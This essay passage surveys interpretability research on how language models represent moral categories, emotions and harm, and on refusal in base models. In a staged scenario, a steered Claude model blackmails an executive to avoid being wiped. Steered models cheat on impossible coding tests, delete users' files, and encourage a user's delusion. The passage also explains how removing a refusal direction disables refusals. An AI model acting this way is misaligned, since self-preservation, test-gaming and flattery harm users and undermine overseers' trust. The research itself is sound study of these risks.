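In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) examined the internal vectors of BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in missing words, mainly in books and Wikipedia. They took its vectors for questions such as "Should I lie?", using a few dozen verbs at most, and computed the direction along which the vectors varied most. Position along this direction matched people's sense of right and wrong quite well. Its correlation with yes-or-no answers to moral questions was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people online, where 1 would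 be a perfect match. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4, so the score did not depend on the verb alone.

But eating meat scored −0.6, almost as low as eating humans at −0.7. When the researchers picked the starting verbs at random, the scores matched human answers moderately at best, so the result depended partly on their choice of verbs. They also used SBERT, a variant of BERT trained further on pairs of sentences that people had labelled for whether one follows from the other. Bender and Koller count such labels as information beyond form, so this was not a strict test of learning from text alone. Schramowski and colleagues say they were not trying to show that models "understand" morality.

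Both studies are now mostly of historical interest. Language models have since learned from far more text, and companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish base models alongside the assistants made from them. Researchers can therefore look for moral categories in the same model before and after post-training, and it no longer matters much whether the base model answers questions well.

### Five categories in seven pairs of models

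Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, using seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families (7 to 70 billion parameters) and the assistants built on them. They took their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that says moral judgement draws on several partly separate concerns: fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (about purity and degradation) and care (about suffering), which is the closest to harm.

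Yu and colleagues started from one-sentence vignettes that psychologists had written and tested. In one of the care vignettes, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. The researchers had a language model write more vignettes, which human experts reviewed, until each category had a little over 200. They did the same for a control category of social norms, in which people break a convention without doing anything immoral.

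To find the direction for care, they fed each vignette to a model and recorded its internal activity at the last token. This is a list of several thousand numbers at each of the layers through which the model processes text. They averaged the lists for the care vignettes, did the same for the social norms, and subtracted:

v(care) = mean activity for care − mean activity for social norms

After scaling v to length 1, they could score any new text by multiplying each number in its activity by the matching number in v and adding the products. For example, if activity consisted of just two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for care and (3, 2) for social norms, the scaled v would be (1, 0). A new text with activity (4, 7) would then score 4. The 7 would not affect the score because both groups have the same average for the second number.

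A direction computed this way will nearly always separate the vignettes it came from, so the real test used Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral category. The models received only the text of the posts. In all seven base models and for all five categories, posts in a category tended to score higher on that category's direction than non-moral posts did.

The separation was modest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest categories, a random post from a category scored higher than a random non-moral post about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across the base models, the median was 61% for authority and 56% for loyalty. These figures are somewhat inflated because Yu and colleagues reported each result at the layer where the posts separated best. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, non-moral posts tended to score higher than moral ones at about a third of the layers.

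The categories seem to come from pretraining rather than from the human feedback that followed. Yu and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups of posts in units of the spread within each group. In base models it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Post-training increased it by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B, reduced it for all five categories in Qwen2.5-7B, and never changed it by more than 0.14 in Llama-3.1-70B. If human feedback had created the categories, the base models should have lacked them, and post-training should have strengthened them in every model. However, recent pretraining text includes assistants' output, so human feedback may have shaped the base models indirectly.

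Yu and colleagues' results do not settle whether morality consists of several separate concerns or whether all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. They argue that the results favour separate concerns, but five groups of text can separate along five directions and still have an element of harm in common. They also list as a limitation that it is unclear how the geometry relates to the harm-based theory.

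### Six probes and a non-moral control

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measured how much moral categories have in common. In the paper, Orion Reblitz-Richardson studied three OLMo base models, developed by the research institute Ai2, and added liberty as a sixth category. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe for each category on 32 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. The probe multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence as moral if the total passes a threshold. Reblitz-Richardson used the probe's weights as the category's direction.

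The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The six moral directions in the smallest model had an average cosine of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.013, which is almost exactly a right angle. So the model distinguishes six kinds of wrongdoing and also represents something they share, which may be emotional charge rather than morality. Descriptions of cruelty, treason and desecration are all emotionally charged, and only one of the six control probes, sentiment, had to do with feeling. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and proposes emotional controls that would settle the question.

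Ai2 also publishes snapshots of OLMo taken during pretraining. In the untrained network, the moral probes were right 51% of the time, about chance. Their accuracy rose to 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000, while the average cosine rose from 0.06 to 0.34. The test sets were small, with 16 sentences per category, but the trend is clear. The snapshots are better evidence than the comparison of finished models that the categories originate in pretraining, because they show the categories forming before anyone has rated the model's answers.

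Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will lie close to one another, as will loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. Neither study found this pattern. In OLMo, care most often grouped with sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement reflects "corpus statistics" more than the theory, since writing about protecting people resembles writing about protecting sacred things.

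That is plausible, but Reblitz-Richardson did not measure the corpus, and the test of the theory was too weak to count against it. There are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so even if the predicted division had fitted best, there would have been a one in ten chance of that happening by luck. The pairing of care with sanctity is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues found sanctity far from all the other categories in 12 of their 14 models, although both studies found loyalty and authority close together. Different training text could explain the disagreement about sanctity, but so could the different sentences and methods. Ai2 publishes OLMo's training text, so someone could check how often care and sanctity occur together in it.

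The study's result on dilemmas needs similar caution. Reblitz-Richardson had a language model write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of categories. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. A probe for such dilemmas yields a new direction, which would lie entirely in the plane of the care and authority directions if the model represented the dilemma only as a combination of the two. On average, about 12% of a dilemma's direction, measured by squared length, lay in the plane of its own two categories, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated categories.

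The two sides contributed almost equally, which is the main support for the claim that models represent the tension between considerations rather than a verdict. But a model with no notion of conflict might also show equal contributions when a story mentions both a patient's agony and a hospital rule. The paper suggests in one place that the remaining 88% encodes the conflict, and in another that it probably reflects the difference between stories and plain statements.

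### Information a model may not use

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as the Othello researchers recognised. The probes could also probably get much of the answer from individual words, even though Reblitz-Richardson screened the sentences for obvious keywords. They were already right at least 94% of the time at the first of OLMo's 16 layers, where the model has barely begun to combine words. The direction also depends heavily on the examples used to compute it. When Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the care direction in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo from the psychologists' vignettes, its cosine with the original was only 0.19. Some of that difference is noise, because the new direction came from five vignettes, but it is a reason not to assume that a model has a single care direction.

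Other checks suggest that the categories don't depend only on vocabulary. Yu and colleagues found that their care vignettes were barely more negative in tone than the social norms, so the care direction probably isn't just detecting unpleasant words. In OLMo, the care probe also worked well on the dilemmas, which are written quite differently from the sentences it was trained on, but the authority and loyalty probes did little better than chance on them.

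A harder problem is that the categories may track how people talk about harm rather than harm itself. Yu and colleagues broke the care direction of one Llama assistant into finer components, one of which responds to descriptions of large-scale suffering and atrocities. One example of text that activates it is the title of Christopher Marlowe's Elizabethan play *The Massacre at Paris*. The problem hardly matters for a category like disrespect, which depends largely on what a community says and expects, so a model that has learned how people talk about it has learned most of what there is to know. It matters more for physical harm, because whether a substance is poisonous doesn't depend on what people say about it.

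Care is not quite the same as harm. The care category includes mocking a stranger, but it may not include an avalanche that buries a skier, because nobody did anything wrong. To separate harm from talk about harm, researchers would need texts whose wording doesn't match the seriousness of the consequences. They could compare a calm note about running a petrol generator in a closed cellar with a furious review of a restaurant where nobody got hurt.

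Testing whether a model uses a direction requires changing that direction and seeing what happens. Schramowski and colleagues instead used BERT's moral direction to filter GPT-2's output, blocking any continuation that scored badly on it. Given a toxic prompt, GPT-2 had an 87% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in several attempts, and the filter cut this to 31%. Because a separate program read the direction and blocked the text, the result shows that engineers can use the direction but doesn't show whether BERT or GPT-2 does.

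Yu and colleagues came closer with steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activity while it runs. They steered each model along each moral category's direction while it rated items from a moral questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the ratings for that category rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. The directions can therefore influence answers, including in base models. However, the researchers picked the layer where steering worked best for each combination, and they did not measure whether steering changed what the models refuse to do. Reblitz-Richardson tried something similar on OLMo but did not compare the results with random directions, so adding any large direction might have had much the same effect.

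The Othello experiments suggest a better test. While a base model processes the story of the woman who lifts a hot pan by its bare handle, researchers could remove whatever direction in its activity seems to represent the injury. If the model then gets worse at predicting "blisters", its predictions about the rest of the kitchen stay the same, and removing random directions has no such effect, then a representation of harm was helping it predict the text. This result would be much stronger evidence of recognition than a probe can give.

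Even an excellent representation of harm inside a model would not be evidence that the model is averse to harm. The model might still truthfully answer a question about suicide methods when it should have recommended a helpline, a failure that *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* warns of.

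## A drug dose that rises from safe to lethal

Tylenol is an American brand of paracetamol, a painkiller that most adults can safely take in doses of 1,000 mg, up to about 4,000 mg a day. Larger amounts can destroy the liver, yet people who have taken an overdose often feel well for the first day. So when someone writes happily that they have just swallowed 8,000 mg, the tone of the message gives no sign of danger. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave messages like this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant made by their employer, Anthropic, and measured how its internal activity changed with the dose. They also compared the assistant with its own base model, so their study is relevant to aversion to harm as well as recognition of it.

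### Directions for 171 emotion words

Sofroniew and colleagues expected emotion concepts to form in pretraining, since a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. To look for these concepts, they listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories in which a character feels each emotion. Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or 205,200 in total. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. In one story for "afraid", a scientist whose rival has done similar work can't bring himself to accept a video call and has lost eight pounds. In one for "calm", a cook hears that the head chef has retired and keeps chopping vegetables with steady strokes.

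The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its internal activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted averages to get a direction for each emotion, as Yu and colleagues did for care, but they compared each emotion with the average across all emotions. Finally, they recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed the main patterns of variation in that activity from every direction, so that the directions would respond less to features unrelated to emotion.

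The resulting directions make sense. For example, adding the "afraid" direction raises the probability of tokens such as "panic" and "terror". The direction is also active when a user writes that someone is breaking into their apartment and their phone is almost dead, even though the user doesn't mention fear.

But a story about fear uses distinctive words even when "fear" isn't one of them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well such words identify a story's emotion. He took stories that another team had generated with the same instructions for 12 emotions, and represented each as the average of fixed vectors for its words, ignoring their order. These averages picked the right emotion out of 12 between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. In a separate collection of human-written comments, removing every comment that contained an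 emotion word or a synonym barely lowered performance. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves expected that simple word vectors might show a similar arrangement of emotions. Finding a direction for "afraid" is therefore weak evidence that a model represents danger. Barenholtz's method can't account for results from tests where the words stay the same and only a quantity changes. He names such tests, along with steering, as the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

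### Changing one digit

In the simplest version of the dose test, a user writes "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". The researchers varied X and measured the model's activity at the last token before the assistant's reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction became less active.

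In a harder version, the message is cheerful even when the dose is dangerous. The user feels great, says all the pain is gone after taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. The two messages differ by a single digit. At that digit, the model's early layers showed no clear systematic difference. In later layers, the direction for "terrified" was more active for 8,000 mg, and the difference was largest just before the reply.

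This is strong evidence against simple word matching. Both messages use the same words, the emotional words are all happy, and the digit eight isn't frightening by itself. To respond differently, the model has to combine the digit with the zeros, the unit and the drug, which is consistent with the early layers showing no difference. In the simpler version, the response grew with the dose, which is also evidence that the model tracks severity.

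The directions also reflect more than the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. The emotion directions at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those just before the reply (correlation of 0.11).

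"Afraid" may partly represent the worried answer the model is preparing, since activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional tone very well (0.87). Post-training teaches an assistant to give worried answers to people who have taken overdoses. However, the "terrified" direction had already begun to respond to the larger dose within the user's cheerful message, which suggests the model was also assessing the situation.

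The model may still have learned only that a large number near "Tylenol" goes with words like "overdose" and "emergency", without representing anything about livers, because package leaflets and poison-control websites often repeat the limit for paracetamol. It might even associate any large number of milligrams with danger. Researchers could test these explanations by changing the drug in the text, since 8,000 mg of vitamin C would probably do no worse than upset the stomach. They could also write "sixteen extra-strength tablets", which is the same 8,000 mg of paracetamol without the large number, or describe a toddler taking an ordinary adult dose.

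If the model passed such tests, the remaining objection would be that it had learned about the danger only from text, as most people do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also been through post-training, which is a more serious limit on what the dose test can show about models trained only to predict text. The test shows what an assistant can represent, but not whether its base model would respond the same way.

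### Choosing between 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues next asked whether the emotion directions influence the model's choices. They wrote 64 activities, eight in each of eight categories, ranging from helping someone who is struggling to planning a terrorist attack. They labelled two activities A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two letters. They did this for every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions.

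They summarised the answers as Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten times for every loss. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583.

The more active the "blissful" direction was while the model read an activity, the higher that activity's score tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). When the "hostile" direction was more active, the score tended to be lower (−0.74). To test whether the directions influenced the scores, the researchers added one direction at a time while the model read half of the activities, and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them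 by 303. Across 35 emotions, a direction's original correlation with the scores predicted the effect of adding it (r = 0.85). If adding a direction had only disrupted the model's choices, as any large push might, scores wouldn't have risen for some emotions and fallen for others in the predicted order.

Some of the 212 points may have come from the model failing to recognize the activity, rather than from a stronger preference for a harmful activity. When the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while adding a moderate amount of "blissful", it described the fraud as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the greater strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter.

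Steering also changed the model's behavior in staged scenarios. In one, an AI email assistant learns that a company executive is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair. In that role, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, strengthening "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70% over the range the researchers tried, sometimes with no sign of emotion in the model's writing. When a user worried that their paintings predicted disasters, the model pushed back politely by default but encouraged the belief when the researchers added "loving".

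These results give reason to doubt that a better grasp of harm would by itself keep a model from causing it. The same model, with the same knowledge, never blackmailed the executive when the researchers added the "calm" direction, but did so in most runs when they added "desperate", even though the blackmail would have been equally harmful in both cases. Users can't add a direction to the model themselves, but they can write text that activates one. The "desperate" direction became more active as the model read about its approaching deadline, and it tended to be more active on the versions of the scenario that produced more blackmail.

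### The same activities before post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran the base model on questions that people might ask an assistant, some neutral and some emotionally charged. They used the emotion directions they had found in the assistant to measure how active each emotion was just before the reply. The pattern across emotions correlated at 0.83 between the two models on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones. Post-training shifted the activations in much the same way for both kinds of question, towards "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" and away from "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". Because the researchers didn't extract separate directions from the base model, these comparisons are valid only if each direction means the same thing in both models.

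In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) extracted emotion representations from a base model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, using new stories that Claude had written to the original design. The emotions' positions along their main axis of variation correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, close to the 0.81 in Claude. However, much of the arrangement was already present in the model's fixed list of token vectors, before any layer had processed the text, as Barenholtz would predict. Hollowell's follow-up on three sizes of Gemma 2, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), found that post-training left the arrangement almost unchanged. The arrangement therefore seems to come from pretraining, though neither study tested whether it affects behaviour.

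The test with the 64 activities is more informative because it measures choices as well as internal activity. Sofroniew and colleagues published every score for both models in their appendix. For five of the eight categories, the table gives the average score and how active the "hostile" direction was, on average, while the model read the activities.

| Activities | Elo, base | Elo, assistant | "Hostile", base | "Hostile", assistant |
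|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (explaining science) | 1,793 | 2,002 | −0.014 | −0.013 |
| Neutral (proofreading) | 1,483 | 1,583 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Annoying (being interrupted) | 1,182 | 1,177 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Misaligned (escaping human oversight) | 1,475 | 944 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Unsafe (defrauding elderly people) | 1,200 | 599 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The "hostile" direction showed almost the same pattern across categories in the two models, with far more activity on unsafe activities than on annoying or neutral ones. But the base model's choices hardly reflected this difference. It ranked unsafe activities about level with annoying ones, misaligned activities level with office work, and helping to plan a terrorist attack (1,182) above working on something boring (1,022). The assistant ranked unsafe activities far below everything else.

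This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can recognize harm without being averse to it. The base model's internal activity resembled the assistant's, which would be unexpected if the base model could not tell fraud from proofreading. Post-training seems to have left that distinction mostly unchanged and altered how the model used it. The link between emotions and choices also existed before post-training, since steering the base model with emotion directions shifted its preferences in the same way (r = 0.87).

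The base model's preferences were weaker, so the researchers scored each of its choices as a win or loss instead of using the probabilities. This means the two sets of scores are not on quite the same scale, and the order within each column is more reliable than the gaps between columns. But the measurement was sensitive enough to show that the base model clearly preferred helpful activities to annoying ones, so noise is probably not the only reason annoying and unsafe activities scored almost the same.

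"Hostile" is also a rough proxy for harm. In the base model, it was more active for stalking an ex-partner (0.032) than for mass-casualty attack instructions (0.013), so its activity doesn't consistently rise with severity. It may respond mainly to malice between people, and partly to words such as "harass".

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation that fits these results. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict a crime novel, a model needs to represent the harm in a fraud whether the next line belongs to the fraudster or the victim, but only some of the characters it simulates are averse to fraud.

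However, this base model had probably learned from text by or about AI assistants in its pretraining data. When asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it, it called itself an AI assistant "created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". Its similarity to the finished assistant may therefore overstate what a model would learn from human writing alone. This makes its indifference to unsafe activities more striking, because its training data evidently included examples of how a harmless assistant describes itself.

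### Does understanding harm require being able to suffer it?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts drive it to express itself and behave somewhat as a person with the emotion would. They don't claim that it feels anything. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this with a laptop, which can store and retrieve an image without anyone supposing that it experiences remembering. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise describes the evidence as about emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". The directions also differ from human feelings. The model uses the same ones for the assistant, the user and fictional characters, and they mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, while a person who has had terrible news stays sad through a cheerful sentence.

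A sceptic can therefore accept every result above and still say that a model with a concept of fear but nothing to be afraid of doesn't understand harm. One argument is that part of what makes a burn bad is how it feels, so someone who had never felt anything might know that people avoid burns without knowing what they are avoiding. On this view, a system would need feelings (affective grounding) as well as sensorimotor grounding to understand harm.

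Another argument comes from moral sentimentalism, the view that moral judgement depends on feeling. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that we tell virtue from vice by sentiments of approval and disapproval. A modern sentimentalist would find the base model's scores unsurprising, and would say that the model had sorted the frauds from the favours but had no feelings to give it a reason to prefer one to the other.

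People who lack a particular kind of experience provide a test of the first argument. The philosopher John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn colour words but never understand colour. In 2021 the psychologist Judy Kim and colleagues compared blind and sighted adults and found that the blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups inferred, for example, that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had apparently learned a working theory of colour from conversation and reading.

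People born unable to feel physical pain are a closer comparison. The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported in 2006 that such patients rated the pain in verbally described situations much as other people did, and were about as likely to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction, they gave lower and more variable ratings and felt less distress. A text-only model learns about pain only from descriptions, which these patients judged well. The cheerful overdose message is more like the videos because the victim shows no distress, yet Claude's internal activity still reflected the danger.

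But many of these patients injure themselves repeatedly as children, biting their tongues or leaning on hot surfaces, although adults warn them. Pain protects people without their having to remember anything, while knowledge of harm protects them only if they recall it at the right moment and put it ahead of whatever else they are doing.

A sentimentalist can fairly reply that blind people have four other senses, and that people who can't feel a burn still know grief, fear and humiliation. Each group lacks one kind of experience and can build on the rest, while a language model may have none. The studies show that someone can understand a particular harm without having suffered it, but they don't show that a system incapable of any suffering could understand harm.

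*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a direction for pain inside 25 models, including 11 base models. The direction separated descriptions of pain from closely matched descriptions of fear, anger and harmless sensations, although Barenholtz achieved much of that separation with averaged word vectors. In conversations, it responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When it was added to some Qwen models, they chose to press buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's parameters or their own parameters in more than half of trials, compared with at most 5% without it. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction disrupts the avoidance of harm more than it drives the model to escape its own state. They leave open whether any model is conscious. Strengthening the direction made these models less gentle, which is the opposite of what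 we would expect if sympathy grew out of one's own pain, as a sentimentalist might hope.

Psychopathy is the usual test case for whether moral judgement needs feeling, because people with psychopathic traits show little guilt or empathy. Psychologists have often tested their moral understanding by checking whether they distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Young children typically say that if the teacher allowed it, talking without raising a hand would be fine, but hitting a classmate would still be wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders failed to make this distinction, which suggested that people need normal emotional responses to understand how harming someone differs from breaking a convention.

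The offenders' mistakes were odd, however, because they treated the conventional rules as if they were moral ones too. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to look reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a version of the task designed to make such a strategy useless. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict performance, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did. Other researchers doubt that the distinction measures understanding of harm at all. Daniel Kelly and colleagues found in 2007 that many people who condemned whipping a sailor today thought it acceptable on a ship three hundred years ago, so ordinary judgements about harm can depend on custom. In other studies, people have judged harmless but disgusting acts to be wrong everywhere.

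On this evidence, psychopathy seems to involve a lack of aversion to harm more than a failure to recognize it, and the base model's scores show a similar pattern. The comparison is limited because people with psychopathic traits grew up with bodies and feel pain, anger and boredom. But it suggests that feeling matters more for caring about harm than for identifying it, and post-training can produce at least the outward behavior of caring by other means.

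Psychopathy also fits poorly with the idea that a lack of feeling makes a system easy to manipulate. The standard checklist for psychopathy includes manipulativeness but not gullibility. Swindlers can also exploit a person's feeling for others, for example by calling and pretending to be a grandchild in trouble.

Language models can be sensitive to emotional words whether or not they feel anything. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to short descriptions of people's actions and had seven models rate how acceptable the actions were. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, by more than a point on a seven-point scale in the most sensitive model. Sometimes an emotion is relevant, since remorse may be evidence of a person's character. But in one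 test, the researchers added the same emotion to reasonable and unreasonable claims. This gave the models no reason to change how they ranked the claims, yet the ranking reversed in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no such systematic shift. The larger models' judgments shifted less than those of the smaller ones, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the least affected.

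## Base models that refuse harmful requests

Claude's base model ranked unsafe activities about level with merely annoying ones, yet other base models often refuse harmful requests. Many researchers had assumed that models could learn to refuse only in post-training, since people on the web answer all sorts of questions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Base LLMs refuse too*.

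### A hundred harmful requests

One study gave three base models, and the chat models built on them, 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers malware, fraud, harassment and physical harm, among other topics. The base models were Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion), whose chat version is called Vicuna. The study counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

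Kissane and colleagues formatted each request as a dialogue, with labels for the user and the assistant, so that the base models would answer it. For LLaMA 1, they kept the labels but left out Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, because that description might have influenced the base model's answers.

Counting refusals by their opening phrases is imprecise because it misses refusals worded differently and includes answers that apologise and then help anyway. Small changes to the prompt can also change a base model's answers considerably, so Kissane and colleagues advise against relying on the exact rates. The gap between 48% and 3% matters more, because a model that refused at random would not produce it.

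They also looked inside the models for the cause. Earlier that year, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had compared the average internal activity of 13 chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model, they found one direction in this activity that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models rarely refuse anything. The models refused even harmless requests when the researchers added activity along that direction. For example, one version of Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

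In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues checked whether this direction exists before post-training. They ran four base models on harmful and harmless instructions and measured how closely each model's activity lined up with the refusal direction from the matching chat model. As in the chat models, it lined up closely on harmful instructions and much less on harmless ones. They concluded that post-training makes use of a direction that the base model already has. The same appendix states that base models do not refuse harmful requests. The activity lined up with the refusal direction on harmful instructions even though the base models received only the instruction, with no dialogue to suggest an assistant who might refuse.

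Kissane and colleagues then showed that adding the direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, and many harmless ones. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in Qwen and Gemma, so post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already working in these two models. In LLaMA 1, adding the direction also produced refusals, but removing it did not stop the model from refusing.

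### Did the base models copy ChatGPT?

Readers of the post asked whether Qwen and Gemma were base models in the usual sense. Alibaba and Google trained these models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the web text in their training data may include ChatGPT's refusals. Alibaba's technical report says that Qwen 2's pretraining data included text generated by earlier Qwen models and examples of instructions, and the same may be true of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content.

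Filtering the training data can make a base model refuse more often, even if nobody adds refusals to the data. Suppose people on the web have posted 13 replies to a dangerous question, ten that help and three that decline. A model that learned from all of them would decline about 23% of the time. If a filter removes eight of the helpful replies as unsafe, three of the remaining five decline, and the model's refusal rate rises to 60%.

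Later studies make contamination look more likely for recent models. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data of Olmo 3, a newer model from Ai2, contains documents with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". A human author might have written the first two phrases but is unlikely to have written the third. These documents occur both in the main pretraining text and in the smaller, more selective collection that Ai2 used for the next stage of training.

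Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, counted how often base models from several developers refused or gave a warning. Llama 3.1 did so 19% of the time, and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 did so 48% and 40% of the time. They suspect that Qwen's pretraining data includes examples of safe behaviour. In Olmo 3, the rate rose from 33% to 50% over the later stages of pretraining, before the model had any training as an assistant. These figures aren't comparable with the 48% from 2024, because they also count responses that warn without refusing, and they come from a test designed to weaken refusals. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports rates between 15% and 48% for models that have only been pretrained.

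LLaMA 1 is the best evidence against the objection. Meta collected the model's web text before ChatGPT's release, and other sources such as books and code made up less than a tenth of the data. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations from the chatbot Vicuna, and the reason given was often that it didn't understand or didn't know how. Kissane and colleagues call this "incompetent refusal".

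The discussion under the post includes a test of an even cleaner model, Pythia, which learned from the Pile, a public collection of text that also predates ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests, though much of its output was nonsense.

Pleading inability is common in human writing. On web forums, people often apologize that they can't help because they don't know the answer. LLaMA 1 may therefore have refused harmful requests because they are often difficult, not because they are harmful. Few people know how to write a computer virus, while almost anyone can suggest two benefits of going to college, a typical harmless request in these studies. A model that imitated ordinary people might say it didn't know how to write a virus even if it didn't recognize that viruses do damage. The three base models refused only 3% of harmless requests on average, so LLaMA 1 can't have refused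 more than about a tenth of them, but that doesn't rule out this explanation if the harmless requests were easy. Researchers could test it with harmless but difficult requests, such as how to restore a church organ.

The evidence that models can learn refusal from human writing alone comes from only two models. One refused about half of the requests, often for reasons unrelated to harm, and the other refused an eighth. This evidence supports only the claim that such writing can make a model respond differently to many harmful requests. It doesn't show that Qwen and Gemma would have developed their polished refusals without text from chatbots.

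Contamination matters less for step 1 of the argument than it may seem, because a model trained on text that includes ten thousand chatbot refusals has still learned only by predicting text. If it refuses to help with fraud, training on prediction alone can produce refusal, provided the text contains enough examples. Contamination does undermine the idea that the refusal came from the model's knowledge of what fraud does to people, since the model may have copied another company's chatbot.

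### The character in the prompt

Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt opened with Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a chat with an AI assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The introduction didn't mention harm or include an instruction to refuse. The requests were the same, so the prompt contained no new information about their consequences.

As with GPT-2's survivalist and Crocodile Dundee, what a base model predicts depends on who is speaking. A commenter on the post pointed out that a base model would expect a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant". If the prompt leaves the speaker's character unclear, the model has to allow for several possibilities, and its chance of refusing is a weighted average:

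P(refusal) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(refusal | character, request)

Suppose the reply could come from only two characters, a careful assistant who refuses harmful requests 95% of the time and a henchman who refuses 5% of the time. If the prompt makes the assistant 10% likely, the chance of refusal is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14. If it makes the assistant 95% likely, the chance rises to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, even though each character's refusal rate is unchanged.

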